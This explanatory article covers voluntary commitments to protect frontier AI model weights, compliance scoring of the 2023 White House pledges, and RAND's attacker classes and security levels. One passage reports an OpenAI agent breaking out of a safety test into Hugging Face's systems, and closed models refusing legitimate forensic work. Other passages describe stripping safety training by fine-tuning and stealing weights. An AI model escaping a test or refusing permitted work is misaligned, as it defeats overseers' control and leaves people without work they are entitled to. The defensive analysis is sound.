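# Voluntary commitments to protect AI model weights and manage national security risks from frontier models

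## Model weights and the forms a security promise can take

Voluntary commitments on AI security are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models to protect those models from theft and to test them for national security dangers before release. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed on eight commitments with the White House. Later promises added detail, several governments wrote comparable duties into law, and in June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models.

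### Weights, and how a closed model reaches its users

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

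*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, reports that the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time, take up terabytes. That much data is hard to copy out of a guarded network unnoticed, but it fits on drives that one person can carry. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who stole the weights would pay only this running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND thought the architecture was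 harder to keep secret than the weights and could possibly be deduced from them.

Most leading developers therefore keep the file to themselves. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and only its reply is sent back. A model kept this way has closed weights. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car whose engine the driver may not examine. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

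The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to full publication of weights, code and training data. One option that matters for security is fine-tuning access, in which some developers of closed models let customers train a model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

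### What a stolen copy allows

A developer that catches someone misusing a closed model can respond. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because every request passed through its systems.

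Once a copy of a model's weights is on someone else's computers, the developer cannot see requests, ban accounts, push out a fix or get the file back. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down copies of a published model, which hinders casual users, but a determined person will find the file elsewhere. Takedowns would not remove a copy held privately by a foreign intelligence service, because it would not be on any such site.

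Someone who steals a model's weights can also get rid of its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic, for example, protects its more capable models with classifiers, programs that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. A thief can simply run the model without them. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Removing these takes some work, but not much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the experiments: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues subverted safety training with roughly one hundred examples. Only one capable person has to do this because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, whoever strips the safeguards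 can then redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

The Llama experiments used public weights from a model several generations old, so they are indirect evidence about a stolen frontier model of 2026, but the inference still looks sound. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. The paper also reports that researchers carried out the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its fine-tuning service. It concludes that a company that sells fine-tuning already exposes part of the weakness that a thief would exploit. Unlike with stolen weights, the company can monitor the customer and withdraw the service.

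A developer could try to build in protections that survive theft. One approach, "unlearning", aims to delete hazardous knowledge from a finished model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best of these methods. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that leaving dangerous material out of the training data resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. Developers of open-weight models have a reason to take such steps because they know strangers will have the weights. Developers of closed models may not have taken them, so Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could carry the risks of open ones without any of the mitigations.

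How much a theft would matter also depends on what anyone can download for free. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The Chinese company Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company says trails the top American models but beats some closed ones at certain tasks. By that estimate, someone who stole a model already on general sale would be only months ahead of what is freely available, but stealing a model that its developer has held back as too dangerous would matter more.

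### Four routes out of a company

Theft is one of four ways in which an ability that a company has built can reach people the company did not choose. Security specialists call it exfiltration, which means copying the weights, without permission, out of the systems meant to hold them. The thief may be an outside hacker, anyone from an amateur to a state, or an insider with legitimate access. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy does not announce a success and a victim may never notice. RAND did count at least one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

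In an open release, a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights. Small companies and researchers can then adapt a model they could never have afforded to train, and inspect it for flaws. When an OpenAI agent broke out of a safety test in July 2026 and entered Hugging Face's systems, closed models refused parts of the forensic work because they misclassified the investigators as attackers, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the signatories agreed to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which allowed Meta to sign and continue publishing Llama.

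Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A rival sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In June 2026, Shivam reports, Anthropic complained to a US Senate committee about operators it linked to the Chinese group Alibaba. By Anthropic's count, they drew 28.8 million exchanges from Claude over six weeks through some 25,000 fake accounts. Alibaba denied the accusation. US security agencies issued an advisory on distillation that September, but the July letter from industry treats it as a legitimate engineering method and recommends targeted measures against unlawful extraction. Nobody outside the companies concerned can say how much a rival gains from distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that the share of Kimi's advanced abilities owed to it is unknown.

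Attackers can misuse a model through the normal service without copying its weights. Anthropic has disclosed that attackers in a state-linked espionage campaign used Claude Code, its programming tool, in this way to find vulnerabilities, collect credentials and extract data, with human operators involved at several stages.

Weight security protects against theft but leaves the other three routes open. RAND set misuse of legitimate APIs outside the scope of its study, and observed that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. A company could keep every promise about its weights and still lose much of a model's value to distillation, or have a customer use the model to cause harm. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that the techniques and design knowledge that improve models are far harder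 to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival who obtains weights can use them immediately, while one who learns a technique still has to pay for the training run.

### Why promises about theft and promises about testing go together

The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains both kinds of promise. Its first commitment is to red-teaming, which means attacking a model or trying to make it do harm to learn what it can do, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks. Its third is to protect unreleased weights. The security of weights was mainly a commercial concern until recently, as Sella Nevo, an author of the weights study, said when RAND published it.

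When testing shows that a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, developers usually limit who may use it and for what. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It offered the model for defensive work to firms such as Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase and to roughly 40 other organisations, with no plan for general release (Fortune, 2026). By October, Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks, with fewer automatic blocks on their requests (Anthropic, 2026). Such limits depend on checking users, so they don't restrict someone who steals the weights.

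Companies acknowledge in their own policies that other safeguards depend on keeping model weights secure. Magic, a coding-model developer, wrote that its refusal training and misuse monitoring are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, found that all twelve published company policies include limits on deployment and all except that of the South Korean company Naver include weight security.

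Companies also use test results to decide how strictly to secure a model. Strict security costs money and slows research, so most of these policies reserve the strictest measures for models that cross a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. This approach depends on the quality of the tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model crossed its threshold, but it applied the higher protections anyway.

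### The forms of obligation, from pledge to order

The instruments run from a promise that costs nothing to break to a command that a company must obey at once.

| Form | What holds the company to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Reputation and the government's goodwill | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Company policy | The company's own management, which can also rewrite the policy | Frontier safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards |
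| Agreement with an agency | Terms that both sides have accepted | Model testing by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Code of practice linked to a law | Signing is optional, but the law behind the code is not | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Statute | Regulators, courts and penalties | California's Senate Bill 53 |
| Official order | A government decision about particular companies or products | The June 2026 export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

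The steps are less separate than they look in a table. Bengio and colleagues class the EU code as non-binding, but it exists to give effect to the EU's AI Act, which is binding. California's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This gives a company's policy legal force, although the company still decides much of what the policy contains. A statute can therefore demand less of a company than a voluntary pledge does.

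Governments have had reasons to begin with voluntary commitments, a weak form of security promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow one standard across countries with different laws. But a company can sign and do nothing, do only part of what it signed, or act in ways no outsider can verify, and the signature alone may give the public the impression that the company has acted. The White House called its 2023 list "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended it to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

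### Four questions to ask of any promise

Promises about weights or testing, whatever their legal form, can be compared by asking what exactly the company promises, who checks, what happens if the company breaks the promise, and which models and companies it covers. After scoring sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and allow public verification.

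A company can fail to meet a security commitment only if the commitment is precise. Under the 2023 text, companies keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment", a phrase that almost any environment could satisfy. Anthropic's later standard calls for security that can stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which an expert could test.

Commitments to protect model weights are unusually hard to check. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published, and they accept that a company may have good security reasons to say little about how it protects its weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that says little is being discreet or neglecting security, so someone has to inspect its protections from the inside. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems.

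A penalty imposed only after a theft comes too late, because stolen weights cannot be recovered. To prevent harm, developers must face consequences for weak security before anyone exploits it.

A security promise can mean little if it covers too few models, and its coverage is easy to overlook. Where the July 2023 commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. They therefore did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, the best-known models the signatories had on the market.

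## The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration collected signatures for the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

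The sixteen companies accepted nearly the same eight commitments, although their businesses differ. OpenAI and Anthropic focus on building frontier models. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Palantir sells data-analysis software and, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, develops no frontier model. Two of the commitments concern safety (testing models and sharing information about risks), two concern security (protecting weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws), and four, including watermarking and research into bias, concern public trust.

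### What the companies promised about weights

Only the third commitment deals with theft. In its heading, the companies promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the paragraph below it contains four duties.

The companies committed to treat unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property". This describes an attitude more than a measure, and "unreleased" is ambiguous because it could refer to the product or to the weights themselves. When a company sells access to a closed model through an API, the product is released but the weights are not. If "unreleased" refers to the product, the duty ends at launch, when the model may be most worth stealing. The drafters almost certainly did not mean this, and the word "proprietary" in the heading supports the broader reading, but the paragraph itself mentions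 only unreleased weights.

Companies will also limit access to people "whose job function requires it". This is the most concrete of the four duties. It reduces the number of employees who could steal the weights and the number of accounts an outside hacker could use to reach them. But each company decides whose job requires access, and a laboratory could honestly conclude that hundreds of researchers need it. The commitments also set no rule on whether those people may copy the weights or only run the model.

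The companies also promised a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This ties the duty to each company's existing habits, so a company that is careless with its secrets can treat its weights the same way and still keep its word. More seriously, a company protects a trade secret according to what it would lose if a rival obtained it, but if someone steals a model that can help build weapons, much of the loss falls on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

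Finally, companies will store and work with weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Including work as well as storage makes sense, because a company has to load the weights onto servers to run the model, and a thief could steal them there too. The problem is that the commitments don't define "appropriately".

The White House text does not specify which attackers the companies should protect their weights against. A security engineer would need to know this to carry out the commitment, because measures that stop a lone criminal will not stop a foreign intelligence service. The text also names no security standard for weights, although the second commitment gives the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, as an example of a standard for managing AI risks in general. The companies' promises took effect immediately, but there is no deadline for having an insider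 threat programme running.

The commitments also don't make anyone responsible for checking compliance. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The closest thing to an outside check is the fourth commitment, under which companies reward people who report weaknesses in their systems. Their reports may reveal product flaws, but they don't show outsiders who can access the weights. These gaps mattered beyond the White House commitments because the companies that signed further commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 accepted much the same wording on weights.

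### What they promised to test for

The first commitment is more specific. Before each major public release of a model in scope, companies will organise red-teaming by their own staff and by independent experts, with significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a system makes it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which also have defensive uses;
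- the effects of connecting a system to tools, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although later company policies usually group them with the other three. The list is still detailed enough for a tester to start work from, unlike the paragraph on model weights, which does not give a security engineer enough to begin.

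The commitment does not specify what a company must do after a bad test result. The preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but no result requires a company to delay a release or restrict who may use the model. The results also don't change how the company must protect the weights, so a model found to be good at designing pathogens would need the same "appropriately secure environment" as a harmless one.

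The words "major public releases" leave another gap in the promise of testing. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which arguably was not a public release. Anthropic did test the model, one of the most capable hacking models of its time, but the 2023 wording may not have required it to. The wording may also not cover models that a company uses only internally.

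### Which models counted

The July text covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model, probably because few of the eight new signatories were likely to beat GPT-4 soon and the July wording would have covered few, if any, of their models.

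IBM's Granite 3.0 shows the difference between the July and September scopes. Wang and colleagues treat it as IBM's flagship at the end of 2024, and the version whose documentation they cite is small, with eight billion parameters. It was clearly less capable than GPT-4 overall, so it falls outside the July scope. It falls inside the September scope, assuming it was better than anything IBM had in September 2023.

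Neither text makes clear what "current" means. If it means the date of signing, the July scope has widened every year and now covers almost any serious new model, since so many are better than GPT-4 was in 2023. If the comparison moves with the market, a new model that is only the second-best in the world falls outside the July scope. The list of named models suggests the fixed date. The September wording compares a new model with the best the company has "produced", whether or not that model was released to the public. A company that kept its strongest model in-house and released a slightly weaker one could therefore argue that the released model was out of scope.

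The September version also softened the commitments somewhat. Companies would test for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence in the preamble recognised that different companies have different responsibilities. The wording of the third commitment did not change, however, and it made no exception for companies with no weights worth stealing.

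### How long the promises last

The commitments remain in force until regulation covers "substantially the same issues". This prevents a gap between the pledge and the law that was supposed to follow it, but the clause doesn't specify which jurisdiction's regulations count. The EU and California have since passed laws on frontier models. A company could argue that these laws have replaced its pledge, or equally that only a federal law would, and there is no body to settle the question.

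In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that placed binding duties on some developers. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The voluntary commitments predate the order and were never part of it, so they formally remained in place. But the administration that had asked for them was gone, and companies had little reason to think the new one would object if they dropped their commitments.

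In early March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from the transparency section of its website. The company appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. By August, Anthropic (2025) was describing on the same site how it was meeting its voluntary commitments in general. The 2023 commitments therefore seem to still stand, but the public learned that from a watchdog's complaint and a co-founder's reply. There is no procedure for withdrawing from the commitments or for disclosing a withdrawal.

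### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their commitments is the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and applied every indicator to all 16 signatories, producing 480 scores.

A company earned a mark only if it had published evidence that it did what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues collected policies, technical reports, blog posts and other documents by hand, then ran a standard query on the search service Perplexity for each company and indicator to find what they had missed. They accepted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

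Two of the four authors scored everything independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because about half the final scores were positive and two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. That ambiguity matters because a company can easily persuade itself that it has complied if two careful readers with a shared rubric differ on a quarter of the scores.

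The average company scored 53% (52% in one version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, took the top six places. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, while the September group averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a two-month head start explains the difference, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

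Companies scored poorly on the national security parts of the commitments. The average score for red-teaming was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing in all the areas on the White House list. Google had published no evidence of testing for tool use, and Microsoft had published none for self-replication. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only two to earn the mark for sharing information with the government, for agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

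The overall average of 53% would be lower if companies had not received marks for commitments that didn't apply to them. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received all four marks for watermarking by default, as did several other companies. Watermarking scored highest of all the commitments, at 92%.

### Why the weight-security score is 17%

Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments. It had three indicators: security controls specifically for weights, an insider threat programme covering models or AI services, and restricting access to weights to staff who need it. Marking 16 companies on each indicator gives 48 marks in total.

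Wang and colleagues put the average at 17%, but one version of the paper also gives 22.9% for the same commitment. The company-by-company scores support the lower figure. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two marks each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight out of 48, or 16.7%. The other eleven companies (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) scored zero.

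The appendix treats one of the eleven, Palantir, differently, awarding it all three weight-security marks by default on the ground that it isn't a frontier developer. Those marks raise the total from eight to eleven out of 48, or 22.9%.

| | Palantir gets no marks | Palantir gets three marks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 of 48 | 11 of 48 |
| Average | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| Companies on zero | 11 | 10 |
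| Companies with full marks | None | 1 |

The paper reports that eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks, which fits only the first column. Palantir's overall score of 36.7%, or 11 marks out of 30, also supports this reading, because the appendix table adds up to 11 only if the three default marks are left out. So 17% is the figure to use. Palantir could reasonably be excluded because it has no frontier weights to protect, but that would only raise the figure to 18%, or eight marks out of 45.

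### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Some companies narrowly missed getting a mark. Cohere had stated that only authorised employees who needed access could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it got no mark because it didn't mention weights. Inflection also got no mark for restricting access to data and code. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but don't clearly disclose using them on their own models. Meta had announced plans to introduce insider threat detection but gave no evidence that it had done so.

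The mark OpenAI missed was for an insider threat programme. Beside the zero, the appendix cites a 2024 press article about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees. The company may well have had such a programme, or been building one, but the study's rules excluded press reports as evidence.

Another problem is that the study looked at each company's flagship model, while the promise concerns unreleased weights. Meta's flagship at the end of 2024 was Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already published, so they no longer needed protection from theft. Meta still had unreleased models in development, and the third commitment applied to any that were in scope, but Meta's score of zero is little evidence of how it protected them.

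The marks that companies earned also have limits. Anthropic's mark for security controls rests on its own description of measures it was putting in place, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. The study relied on public documents, so it could not test whether those measures worked.

### Disclosure against secrecy

A company with a low score can argue that describing its security would help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, and add that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A company could therefore fully keep its promise to protect model weights but score zero because it disclosed nothing about how it did so.

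Wang and colleagues reply that companies can publish some information about their security without publishing everything. Each of the three weight-security indicators was satisfied by at least one company. Anthropic has disclosed that it has an insider risk programme, and OpenAI has described the tool that controls access to its weights, so other companies can probably reveal as much without making theft easier. The researchers also argue that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and the companies had declared their support for transparency.

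This reply seems right for the three indicators in the study. They test only whether a safeguard exists, and a foreign intelligence service learns almost nothing from hearing that an AI company watches for insider threats, because it would already assume so. The reply's one weakness is that no company satisfied all three indicators, so there is no example of a company that disclosed the full set and came to no harm.

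To judge whether an insider threat programme would catch a spy, an expert needs to know what it monitors, how quickly someone responds to an alarm, and which employees can switch it off. Publishing these details could help a spy, so the expert would need to inspect the programme confidentially. The 2023 commitments did not provide for such inspections.

### Other checks, and what the study recommends

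For the commitments' first anniversary, in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence on information sharing and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was similarly critical, though several interviewees thought the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

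In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, emailed signatories to ask for statements on their progress (Brennan Center, 2025). It planned a report for February 2025 that would also cover a separate accord on AI and elections. Nobody appears to have repeated the full scoring with evidence from 2025 or 2026. The 17% therefore reflects what companies had disclosed two years ago, and several have published much more about their security since. In September 2026 the White House reached another voluntary accord with AI companies.

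Wang and colleagues call for precise commitments, each stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They suggest putting these details in an appendix if the main text has to stay short enough for the public to read.

They also want commitments tailored to individual companies or to the roles companies play in making and selling AI. Palantir, for example, had promised to protect frontier weights that it apparently didn't have, and the scorers could find no satisfactory way to grade it. The White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse had already taken a tailored approach, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

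They suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment, so that the public can verify it. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic matched its commitments to its actions, but stress that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient. Other companies' accounts were often too vague to check. In one statement that Wang and colleagues quote, a company claims to be "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which repeats the promise almost word for word and offers no proof.

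A report of this kind could also show whether the commitments changed anything, which the scores cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had commercial reasons to protect their weights even if they had not signed. Their scores show that they had disclosed some safeguards by the end of 2024, but not that they would have done less without the commitments.

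## RAND's security levels and what protecting weights involves

In May 2024, RAND described the attackers that companies should plan for, which the 2023 commitments had not done. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, lists the ways they could steal a model, and describes five corresponding levels of security. Companies and the writers of security standards have since adopted these levels as a common measure.

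### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attacks into classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, skill, time, money and access behind them. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one class of attack.

| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Typical examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
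| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
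| OC5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The attackers' budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A company moving from SL2 to SL3, or from SL4 to SL5, is therefore preparing for a much bigger increase in attacker capability than the numbering suggests.

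Each class describes a type of operation, and one country can mount operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 against such a state therefore depends on how much the state wants the model.

An employee who tries to steal the weights has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, but may already have access to them. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because good defences against each cost about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

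A company at any level should also have everything from the levels below. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Even so, RAND makes weaker claims about what the higher levels achieve. It says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system stops most top-priority operations.

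### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, including some that nobody else has found |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains or guesses logins, or expands the access they give |
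| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Uses a misconfiguration, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or copies a model through its outputs |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, reads signals that leak from equipment, or reaches isolated networks |
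| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the equipment, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee, or puts pressure on the company |

Nevo and colleagues included an attack vector if they found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems. The list includes distillation because RAND counted mimicking a model as a way of taking it.

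In most cases, an attacker needs only one unguarded attack vector to get around the rest of a company's security. Extra spending on firewalls doesn't make up for an employee who takes bribes, so a company has to protect against every attack vector to some degree before it perfects any one defense.

### Where the estimates come from

RAND's estimates of what each attacker can do are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others were security specialists from government and industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed using each attack vector, on a five-point scale in steps of 20 percentage points, and some then debated the results in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead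 of numbers. RAND therefore describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages.

RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software that trains and runs a model, while a top state (OC5) has more than an 80% chance. Across all 38 attack vectors in the report, amateurs have more than a 20% chance of success with 10 and never more than 60%. OC5 attackers have more than an 80% chance with 20.

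The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it gets the thief closer to the weights. A score of 80% is therefore not the chance that a state could steal a frontier model. A complete theft may take several such steps, and a better-defended company should be better at stopping each one. But each score is for a single operation, so ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

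The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, where the evidence is thinnest. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The report also gives inconsistent counts of the attack methods open only to states, with eight in its text, about a dozen in its summary and nine in its table of scores.

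The scores are also more than two years old. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack vectors that could change very rapidly, but they did not include finding undiscovered flaws in ordinary software. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since become very good at finding these flaws. The estimate that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting one is probably the most outdated.

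### Fewer copies, fewer people and narrower access

RAND urged frontier companies to start with a short list of priorities and thought they could put most of them in place within about a year. Several of these priorities concern who can access the weights and how.

Researchers may copy a model to another server to work on it, and every copy needs guarding. RAND estimated that even ordinary state operations have an over 80% chance of exploiting a spare, less secure copy of sensitive data. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either blocks or tracks down copies that break its rules. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of centrally managed places, and staff can't freely make more copies. It also uses machines that it doesn't share with other organisations, which rules out much ordinary cloud hosting. The company has to pay for dedicated equipment, and researchers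 can't set up wherever is convenient. But the company knows where all the copies are, which is necessary for monitoring or limiting access to them.

Giving fewer people access to the weights protects against stolen logins, bribery and extortion. RAND gave the most capable OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of succeeding through bribery and extortion. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Developing a large model takes people to train it, speed it up, fix it and study it, and SL2 still allows the full development team access.

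Hardened interfaces ease this dispute because they let people work with a model without being able to copy it. At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They use software that accepts only certain requests and returns only certain results, such as text. Trusted researchers who fine-tune a model get an interface that also returns the signals they need for training but still doesn't expose the weights.

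Such an interface is hard to design because someone who can call a function repeatedly can collect the whole model, even if each call returns only a single weight. The security team therefore has to review each permitted function for what it could reveal over many uses. Researchers whose experiments don't fit the approved functions have to wait for a new function or change the experiment. This probably most hinders people who study a model's inner workings, since they need to look at more than its answers.

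### Slowing the data down

Model weights take up far more space than most secrets, so a company can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. For SL4, RAND recommends enforcing this limit in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit.

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying the whole file out takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabyte per second, which is 125 times slower, it takes a million seconds (about 11.6 days).

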